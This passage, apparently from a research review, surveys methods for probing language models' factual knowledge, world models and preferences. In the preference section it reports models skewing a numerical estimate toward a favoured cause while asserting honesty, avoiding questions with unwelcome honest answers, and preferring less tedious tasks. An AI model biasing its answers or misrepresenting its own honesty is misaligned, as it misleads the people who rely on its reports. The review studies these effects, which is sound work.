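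In one example, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. It answered wrongly without reasoning, but when it reasoned, its trace listed the kings in order. The researchers removed the statement about the tenth king and gave the model the rest, and it named him correctly. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to such cues, but their figures for single answers suggest a larger role for computation. In a later experiment, ordinary reasoning reached 27.9% and 56.9% on the two question sets. If those figures are comparable, filler alone produced roughly 80% of the gain. The cues may matter more at higher k, where filler never matched real traces. Their effect may also be somewhat overstated, because the filter did not remove the answer from the list when it appeared there without a direct link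 to the question.

Cues can also mislead when the model invents them. The researchers checked every extracted fact with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers, which would explain why the gap was much smaller among traces on the same question. The gap did not disappear, but even this comparison does not prove that invented facts cause errors, since a trace that has already gone wrong may produce both. A cleaner test would insert false facts into otherwise sound traces.

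OLMo 2 gained little from a reasoning trace in the LUMOS experiments, and its largest model did slightly worse with one on several question sets. OLMo 2 is not a dedicated reasoning model, and multiple-choice questions already show the answer among the options, so a trace had less to help it recall.

### Making rare answers common

Training can turn an answer that a model seldom gives into its usual one. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without a reasoning trace. They rewarded only correct answers. They also removed every test question about a fact that appeared in training, so the models could not succeed by memorising the answers. The average relative gain in accuracy was about 27%. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy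 rose from 30% to 46%.

Before the training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question. They then looked at test questions for which the model's default answer, produced by always taking the most likely token, had been wrong. Training corrected the default answer about 52% of the time when 9 to 16 of the 128 samples had been correct, and 6–13% of the time when none had been.

With one or two samples, the trained models did as well on Natural Questions as the original models did with 16 to 32. With 256 samples, the original models nearly matched the trained ones. The original models could therefore already produce most of these answers, and training mainly made them more probable.

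Reinforcement learning might also have taught the models what kind of answer the questions call for. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers should teach that too, but it changed accuracy on Natural Questions by less than 3 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 13 to 16. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure entities, ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the gain that reinforcement learning did, so the evidence for improved recall is weaker there.

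The method needs an occasional correct answer to reward. It brought no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4–5% accuracy. But training only on questions with no correct answer in 128 samples produced 83% of the full gain, because correct answers to some of them eventually appeared during training.

### Measuring spread by meaning

Pass@k requires someone to know the right answer. Semantic entropy does not, since it measures only how much a model's answers disagree. The researcher samples several answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "the city of Paris" count as one answer. An automatic test of whether each answer implies the other usually does the grouping. If p(C) is the share of answers in group C, then

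semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) · ln p(C)

If a model's answers fall into three groups with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats. High entropy is a useful warning that the model may be making up an answer. Entropy does not show whether the model encodes the fact, because the value here is the same whether the correct answer is in the largest group, the smallest or none of them.

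Semantic entropy cannot detect errors that a model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the default answer and 15 further samples are all wrong and all mean the same thing. The semantic entropy of these answers is zero, as it would be if the model gave the right answer 16 times. A model that has learned a common misconception could easily make such errors. The label depends on the number of samples, because if a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, almost half of all batches of 15 samples will contain only that answer.

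Asking the model to check its own answer might catch some of these errors, but the results are easy to misread. In the LUMOS experiments, the largest OLMo 2 model judged its answers with 84% accuracy on academic questions drawn from its training text and about 54% on questions about later events. But 83% of its academic answers were correct, so it could have scored 83% on those questions by approving every answer. Ye and colleagues interpret the drop as a collapse of self-assessment on unfamiliar material, though they acknowledge that they did not account for the share of answers that were correct.

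### Facts that only the activations reveal

All these methods depend on what the model can produce. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models encode facts that such methods miss. They defined knowledge by ranking. For a given question, it is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all correct–incorrect pairs

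The study tested three external scores and one internal score. The external scores were the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. A black-box researcher can compute all three if the interface returns token probabilities. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on the model's activations for correct and incorrect answers to 2,000 other questions.

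In one case, Gemma-2-9B was asked to name the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. Ranking by probability placed the correct answer higher in three pairs, asking the model to judge each answer did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

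The experiment tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, the researchers collected 1,000 sampled answers and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe beat the best external score for every model and type of question, by an average relative margin of 40%. The margin was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, which makes repeated sampling an impractical way to find such facts.

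The size of the gap depends heavily on the definition. K gives credit for partial success, so a score can do well even if it puts a wrong answer first. A stricter definition would ask whether the top answer is correct, and Gekhman and colleagues report the figures needed to apply it. These are averages over the three models:

| How to choose one answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's default answer | 21.2% |
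| The most frequent of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| The sample with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| The sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| The highest probe score, after adding the reference answer if it was missing | 32.0% |
| Any correct sample, if there is one | 44.3% |

When choosing among answers that the model had generated, the probe did only 6% better, in relative terms, than choosing by probability. Its advantage grows to about 43% when the reference answers that the model didn't generate are added. Those answers have such low probabilities that adding them would hardly affect a choice by probability. Under this definition, most of the hidden knowledge is therefore the ability to recognise answers that the model does not generate. If one correct answer in 1,000 samples counts as knowledge, sampling reveals more than the probe does (44.3% against 32.0%), though some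 of those correct answers will be lucky guesses.

The result also depends on what counts as an external score. The researchers define hidden knowledge as requiring an internal score that beats every possible external one, but they could test only three, with a single wording of each question. None of the three used a reasoning trace or a passage of context, both of which bring out facts that a plain question misses. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context might elicit much of the knowledge that appears hidden. The probe also had an advantage over the external scores because it was trained on labelled examples and they were not.

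The probe may even have learned something about the form of the answers. Its correct training examples were default answers that exactly matched the reference, while its incorrect ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which can produce odd text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that this risk is real. When its models wrote conclusions to logic problems, ten simple features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

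They then removed this clue by having models answer only yes or no to whether a conclusion followed. Qwen3-0.6B answered yes all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. The gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" was larger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89% of the time, and a probe ranked the valid one higher 96% of the time. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the activations. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage in ranking was less than one percentage point.

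A poor threshold cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores. Villuri and colleagues studied logic and mazes rather than stored facts, but their result shows that comparing a probe only with a model's answers can make knowledge look far more hidden than it is. Giving the external methods several wordings of each question, a reasoning trace and the same labelled examples as the probe would make a fairer test of factual knowledge, and would probably shrink the 40% gap.

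## Testing whether outputs fit one consistent model of the world

A model may reproduce many separate facts about a domain without consistently representing how they fit together. For example, it might correctly name thousands of streets in a city but fail to identify where a route has led. Researchers can check this precisely for road maps and board games, because they know every possible situation and legal move.

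### Why legal next moves are not enough

The obvious test, counting how often a model continues a sequence with a legal move, can be misleading. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A move is illegal only if its column is already full, so a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any information about the board.

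Longer continuations reveal more. Vafa and colleagues study domains that a finite automaton can describe. A finite automaton is a finite set of states, with a list of the legal moves in each state and the state each move leads to. For example, imagine a street with four corners, A, B, C and D, from west to east. A taxi starts at A and moves one block east (E) or west (W) at a time, without leaving the street. The corners are the states. The routes EWE and EEW both end at B, so the same continuations are legal after both.

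B and C are harder to tell apart, because the taxi can go either way from both. They differ after two moves, since EE is legal from B but would take the taxi off the street from C. The Myhill–Nerode boundary of B against C is the set of continuations that are legal from B but become illegal from C at the last move. With up to five moves, it consists of EE, EWEE and WEEE. The name comes from a theorem that if an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two states, some continuation is legal from one but not the other.

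### Compression and distinction

A language model gives nearly every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as allowed if the model gives it more than 1%. Their compression test checks whether the model treats two routes to the same state alike:

1. Pick a state at random and two routes of equal length that lead to it.
2. Sample 30 continuations from the model after the first route.
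3. Check whether the model also allows every move in these continuations after the second route. If it rejects even one, the pair fails.

The score is the share of pairs that pass. On the small street, a model that allows EE after EWE but not after EEW should fail. The random Connect Four player passes every time, because it allows every move everywhere. The distinction test catches such models:

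1. Pick two different states and a route to each.
2. List the true boundary between the states, using continuations of up to five moves.
3. Compute recall, the share of this list that the model allows after the first route but not after the second.
4. Sample continuations to estimate the model's own boundary, and compute precision, the share of it that really is legal from the first state but not from the second.

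Suppose a model allows every legal continuation after a route to B. After a route to C, it correctly rejects EE and EWEE but wrongly allows WEEE, so its recall is 2/3. If it also rejects EWW and WEW, which are legal from both corners, two of the four differences in its boundary are false, so its precision is 1/2.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and the compass direction of every move. The state is the current intersection and the destination. One model was trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths after street lengths were altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. Given new pairs of origins and destinations, the models produced valid routes 96–99% of the time, and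 the model trained on unaltered shortest paths found the shortest route for 97% of them.

| Training routes | Next move legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When Vafa and colleagues checked only the next move, the random-walk model passed the compression test every time, but it passed only half the time when they checked full continuations.

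They also drew the map that each model's routes implied. The drawing procedure added a false street only when it could not follow a route on true ones. Even so, the random-walk model's map had streets with impossible directions, such as one labelled northwest that headed east, and streets that would need flyovers above others. As a control, they took correct routes and mislabelled random moves at the model's error rate, which gave a map much closer to the real one. The model's errors were therefore not just random mistakes in writing down a direction. But the control does not rule out that the model has a good map and sometimes mistracks its position on it.

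The models completed fewer valid routes when forced to take detours. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a model's chosen move with the legal move it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With a 1% chance of replacement at each move, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still completed 93% of routes with a 50% chance and 51% with a 75% chance. Its training data included taxis wandering, whereas detours put the shortest-path model in situations that rarely or never appeared in its training data.

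### Two Othello models

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opponent's discs that they trap. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. Without interference, both produced only legal games. The synthetic-game model scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the championship model scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's own, 97% of the synthetic-game model's games remained valid, compared with only 5% of the championship model's.

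The compression score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests treat a low predicted probability as a prediction that the move is illegal. Strong players seldom make bad moves, so a model that predicts them well would give many legal moves a low probability even if it tracked the board perfectly. Its predictions might also reasonably differ between two move sequences that reach the same position, since earlier moves provide clues about the players. The detour result avoids this problem because it counts only illegal moves. However, the random moves in the detours produce positions unlike those in championship games, so the model may track the board better in ordinary play.

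### What a model carries over to new tasks

If a model has learned the states of a domain, it should use them when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this by examining a model's inductive bias, its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way and not another:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and collect 100 labelled sequences.
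2. Train a copy of the model on them.
3. Record the labels it predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 sets of random labels.

A model that relies on the true states should consistently give the same label to sequences that end in the same state and often give different labels to sequences that end in different states. Each property gets a score, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The test needs only the model's outputs, but the researcher must be able to train the model.

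On a street with five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for separating different states. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In this task and in Othello, models were more likely to confuse states that had the same legal next moves. On the four-corner street, such a model would tend to confuse B with C. Grouping states by their legal moves works well for predicting the next move but fails when a task depends on the full state.

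The Othello results are harder to interpret. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than an untrained one, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet when both learned to predict which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%. During pretraining, the model had evidently learned something useful about the board that the random-label test did not detect.

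The same study trained a transformer on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law this is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program searched for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance has no effect at all. When the program used predictions based on the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

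A transformer can also learn a consistent model of orbits that isn't Newton's. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the transformer had to learn from data which positions were close together, and it learned this poorly. Liu and colleagues instead gave small transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training. They then used linear probes to see which quantities were present in the activations.

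A transformer given only the last two positions represented the force almost perfectly (R² of 0.999). One given 100 positions represented the force less well (about 0.9) but the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). It apparently fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, which resembles Kepler's description of orbits more than Newton's. This also gave better long-range predictions. A model can therefore fail a test for Newton's laws because it uses another consistent description of orbits. That is unlikely to explain the original transformer's failure, because it represented position poorly.

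### Large general models

Nobody appears to have repeated the automaton tests on the large general models of 2026. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues ran a version on eight language models, using puzzles about seating three people. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues so far leave open. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with enough clues to fix the arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave inconsistent answers about whether some further clue was possible. The highest compression score among the eight models was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 110B.

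That test is strict, because a model fails if it is inconsistent on even one of five further clues. If a model misjudged 10% of clues at random, its two answers about a clue would match 82% of the time, and all five pairs would match only 37% of the time. A model could therefore represent the arrangements correctly and still score low because of occasional mistakes.

The 2025 study included a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without being told what the values represented, and had to predict the remaining values. Most predictions were poor, even though the force within one solar system depends only on distance. Newton's law was presumably in all the models' training data, so they may have failed to recognise when it applies.

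*Grid-Bench* (2026) tests whether more recent models can report the complete state of a small simulated world after a series of events. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 95% after one event to 13% after 64. Making an error on about 3% of events, without correcting it, would be enough to cause this drop, so the model may have learned the rules but apply them unreliably.

Detours can also expose this kind of weakness in language models. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) retested a model trained for navigation on 10,000 routes it had completed correctly, forcing it onto a different road partway through each one. The model's next choice was a valid road only 12% of the time. The paper concludes that the model's understanding of the road network is incoherent, but the model may instead have failed to track its position after the detour.

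### A good map used unreliably

Behaviour alone often cannot show whether a model has a bad map or uses a good one badly, so Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the taxi model trained on random walks. They could identify the current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also found information about how streets connect the intersections. A probe could predict which intersection came next for 89% of legal moves at intersections left out of the probe's training.

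The model also used this map. When Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, the model chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. They traced most illegal moves to moments when the signal for the current position was weak and signals for other intersections interfered with it. This happened most often late in a long route when the destination was still far away, a combination that almost never occurred in training.

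They then re-examined the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the activations after both routes indicated the correct shared intersection, even though 94 of the pairs had failed the test. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the routes fixed lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17. The test therefore measured how well the model handled the rest of the journey, as well as whether it represented the two routes as meeting at the same intersection.

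Strengthening the correct position signal after every move raised the share of rides with only legal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, leaving about two-thirds of the original gap to a perfect score of 1. Many of the model's illegal moves happen because it loses track of its position, but this experiment doesn't show that this explains all of the inconsistency.

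The model's training was also incomplete. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, and its compression score was 0.65. Also training it to predict its own next internal state raised the score to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under frequent random detours from 85% to 95%. But another variant, trained to predict several moves ahead, scored 0.32 on compression and still completed 87% of routes with detours, so a low compression score does not always mean that a model navigates badly.

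This defence does not apply to the models trained on shortest paths. By the same standard, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of intersections in one model's activations and 17% in the other's, and their probes for street connections were right for 24% and 12% of moves. These models did represent the direction of the destination, which, combined with local rules about legal turns, could produce many good routes without an accurate map.

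The pattern of errors gives a black-box researcher some evidence about which explanation is right. If a model has a good map but loses its place, its illegal moves should tend to be legal at the intersection it has confused with the real one, and they should become more common as its position gets harder to track. A model with only local rules should make errors even on short, easy routes when two places look alike locally but differ a few moves later. Its errors may also become more common on long routes, so an increase with length can't by itself distinguish the two explanations. The strongest evidence comes from changing the model's internal representation of its position and checking whether its later moves fit the new place on the same map, which requires access to the activations.

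## Estimating preferences and values from many choices

Researchers can check some of a model's answers against a street map or the rules of Othello. They have no similar reference for what a model would choose, so they start by testing whether its choices are consistent with each other. A preference here means only a disposition to choose one thing over another, as in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), and does not imply that the model feels anything.

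### From choices to a scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described two states of the world to a language model, asked which it would prefer, and let it answer only "A" or "B". They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they compared only some of the pairs, concentrating on those whose outcomes the model seemed, from its earlier answers, to value about equally.

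To turn the choices into numbers, they fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome, meaning how strongly the language model favours it, as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next. The utility of outcome x follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and the outcome with the higher utility on a given occasion wins. Then

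P(x chosen over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The denominator is the combined standard deviation. If it equals 1 and the language model chooses x over y 84% of the time, the two means differ by 1, because Φ(1) is about 0.84.

Suppose the language model also chooses y over a third outcome z 84% of the time, again with a combined deviation of 1. Then x and z should differ by 2, and the model should choose x over z about 98% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no single scale fits its choices well. Researchers therefore test a fitted scale on comparisons they left out of the fitting, as they do with similarity maps.

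Mazeika and colleagues found that the scales predicted such comparisons better for more capable models. Cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. More recent studies found similar results. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted separate scales for religions, animals, countries and policies in seven newer models, and the scales predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles and stronger preferences in the more capable of their 20 models.

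### What an exchange rate between lives means

The most striking claims in *Utility Engineering* concern human lives. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for that of one atheist. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To calculate such rates, they fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good X, such as N lives saved in a given country:

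U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

The exchange rate is the ratio of quantities that gives two goods the same utility. If two countries share the same slope a and their values of b differ by g, the rate is e^(g/a).

A rate of ten can therefore describe very different behaviour. With a slope of 1 and a gap of 2.3, the rate is e^2.3, or about ten, and a model with a combined deviation of 1 favours the preferred country in 99% of choices between equal numbers of lives. With a slope of 0.1 and a gap of 0.23, the rate is also about ten, but the model favours that country in only 59% of such choices. The rate is high in the second case mainly because the model hardly responds to how many lives are at stake.

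### How the questionnaire shapes the answers

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the country comparisons with GPT-4o but had it rate its preference on a scale. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle for every pair of the 11 countries. Without that option, it favoured some countries over others.

A model with no leaning should favour neither country once researchers average over both orders, so forced choice seems to reveal a tendency that the neutral option hides. But the tendency may only be a tie-breaker. The neutral answer is also an imperfect measure, because developers presumably train models to say that all lives are equal. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates, so their result does not show how strong the tendency is.

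Less meaningful changes also had large effects. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and either reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in people's answers to the same surveys. A researcher could easily mistake an effect of the question's format for a cultural leaning in the model.

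The usual control is to ask every question with the options in both orders and average the results. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that answers "A" in both orders is expressing indifference. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging counts the repeated "A" answers as an even split, which made the fitted scales more accurate for many models.

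The argument works for GPT-4o because its position bias appeared only when the options were close. If a model answers nearly every question with the same letter, averaging makes it look indifferent between all the options, even though it may have ignored their content. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) left DeepSeek out of one of its comparisons for this reason. Researchers therefore need to report both the average and how often the choice changes with the order.

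Other designs add further controls. Wang and colleagues estimated position bias as a separate term in their fitted model and found that it was large in several language models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) varies the wording and replaces the labels "A" and "B" with random letters. *Social Priors* (2026) lets the model opt out and sets the utility of opting out to zero. A negative utility for a task then means that the model would rather decline it, whereas a forced choice between two tasks shows only which one the model prefers.

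Mazeika and colleagues also reworded the questions, changed the labels, translated everything into six other languages and placed the questions after unrelated programming text. The scales for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. Translation had a larger effect in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, where it shifted the answers of eight models to 18 dilemmas by about 0.20 on average. The relations between the models changed little, so comparing models in one language may be safer than describing a single model in absolute terms.

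### Changing the purpose of the question

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the purpose of a question rather than its wording. Five models made the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. The researchers used 50 outcomes and compared every pair 20 times in each context, 10 in each order.

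The broad ranking was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between them. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and rankings were least stable for animal welfare, human lives and the model's own preservation. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

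Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, here defined as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with "no change" set to zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this spread would appear even if context had no effect, because the highest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the lowest, and ratios become very unstable when a utility is close to zero. In a companion experiment on one Llama model's rankings of countries, however, changing the context produced a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording and 5% for changing the temperature.

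These shifts need not mean that the model's preferences changed. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what a typical Reddit user would choose, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from a change in the model's own preferences. Leaving out the task does not solve the problem, because that condition gave some of the most unusual rankings.

The broad order of outcomes and the rise in coherence with capability hold up under all these checks, but the claim that a model values one nationality at a particular multiple of another does not. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to distrust magnitudes. The researchers asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $100 for one item and $70 for another, they should pay $30 to exchange the cheaper item for the more expensive one. The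 models' answers broke such rules often enough that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them.

### Values in real conversations

Researchers can also look at the values a model expresses in ordinary use, instead of asking it about hypothetical outcomes. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, did this at Anthropic with a week of conversations between users and Claude. Of 700,000 conversations, they kept about 308,000 that involved some subjective judgement. A language model read each one and named the values that Claude's replies stated or demonstrated, such as transparency or healthy boundaries.

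This produced 3,307 distinct values, which the researchers arranged in a hierarchy under five headings: practical, epistemic (concerning knowledge), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values were the most common. To protect users' privacy, the researchers relied on automated reading and aggregated results, so outsiders cannot check a label against the conversation it came from. Only the provider has the records needed to repeat the study.

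The counts also depend on what people ask about. If v is a value and t a topic, then

share of conversations with v = Σₜ (share of conversations on t) · P(v | t)

Suppose Claude mentions healthy boundaries in 30% of conversations about relationships and nowhere else. If those conversations make up 10% of the total, the value appears in 3% of all conversations. If they fall to 5%, it appears in only 1.5%, although Claude has not changed. Comparing conversations on the same topic removes most of this effect. But Claude may also express a value only because the user did so first or asked for a text that defends it. The counts therefore describe what users encounter well, but they are weaker evidence of what the model would favour if the choice were its own.

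### Scenarios that divide models

Giving the same scenarios to several models removes the influence of users' choice of topic, but most questions would reveal little about how the models differ because their preferences are so similar. When Wang and colleagues compared how pairs of models ranked ten types of question, the median correlation was about 0.79. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) therefore looks for scenarios where models disagree.

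The study generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another, and gave them to twelve leading models. For example, a user might ask for an honest opinion of a eulogy they are about to read, which sets honesty against kindness. Researchers can score each reply by how far it favours honesty, then use the standard deviation of the scores across models to measure disagreement without deciding which reply is right. The scenarios with the most disagreement show where the models differ in character. The study found that model families differ systematically in which values they put first.

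Disagreement between models also pointed to problems in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Replies violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios with high disagreement. The study attributes this to principles that contradict each other, are ambiguous or are too coarse to separate good replies from poor ones. Some of the link may be automatic, since models that take opposite courses of action cannot all comply with a specification that requires one of them.

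This measure cannot detect a bias that all the models share. Choosing scenarios on which models disagree also makes them look more different than they would in everyday use.

### Whether preferences predict actions

All of these choices might differ from what models would choose if they had to act on them. Wang and colleagues therefore required models to carry out the task they chose. In one experiment, models chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. Models chose the smaller number more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same length of output, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

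The researchers took text that models write when free to choose what to write, and worked backwards to questions that would prompt it. The models almost always favoured these questions. Wang and colleagues call this leisure-seeking, but it may only mean that models favour prompts that lead to text they already tend to write.

A model's preferences between tasks do not show whether it will work harder for an outcome it favours. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by telling models that their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation was a competition entry, and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Three other language models then compared two entries without knowing which outcome was tied to each. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality.

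| Entry written with | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high | An outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| The description "world-class" | The description "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The models could therefore write better when the prompt called for it, but the outcomes they ranked high had no detectable effect. The high- and low-ranked outcomes came from the same domain, and in three of the four domains both involved saving lives, so the contrast may have been too mild to matter. The models did worse work for harmful causes, which shows that consequences can have an effect. The experiment is good evidence that rankings of countries or religions do not motivate these models, and weaker evidence that none of their preferences do. According to Zhou and Ackerman,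 Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

Preferences may have more influence on judgements that are hard to check. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Swapping the sides changed most models' estimates. In one case, the good cause would receive the donation if the estimate was no more than 40 million. In the summary of Claude Opus 4.6's trace, the estimate fell from 54 million to 36 million, alongside repeated claims that it was honest.

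In the same study, Betley and colleagues linked stated preferences to behaviour more directly. They asked models which leisure activities they preferred, then separately asked them to pick one of two activities at random for a user. The GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred.

Evidence from agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions with tools, is still limited. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result, but in their experiment the sponsor's donation was a distant reward for doing the task well, whereas here the recipient was part of the task itself.

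A fitted scale can also fail to predict an action that is itself a choice, such as a move in a strategic game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted models' preferences from their answers to direct questions, then used them to predict moves in the final round of several games, where a player has no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and the effect on the environment varied by game and model. A model might also choose differently if it suspects it is being tested. A scale fitted to hypothetical choices therefore needs to be checked in the setting where it will be used.

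## Checking interpretations against planted answers, and what behaviour cannot settle

A fitted utility scale may predict a model's choices well without explaining them. Interpretations of real models are hard to check because nobody knows the true explanation. Researchers can get round this by planting an answer. They train a known rule or habit into a model, then see whether an investigator who does not know what it is can find it. The investigator is usually another language model, since a fair comparison of methods takes thousands of attempts.

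### Rules hidden in a small model

Planted answers also let us measure what access to the parameters adds. The comparison is easy to get wrong, because a white-box tool may only recover information that prompting the model would also have revealed. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and they designed their experiment to control for it.

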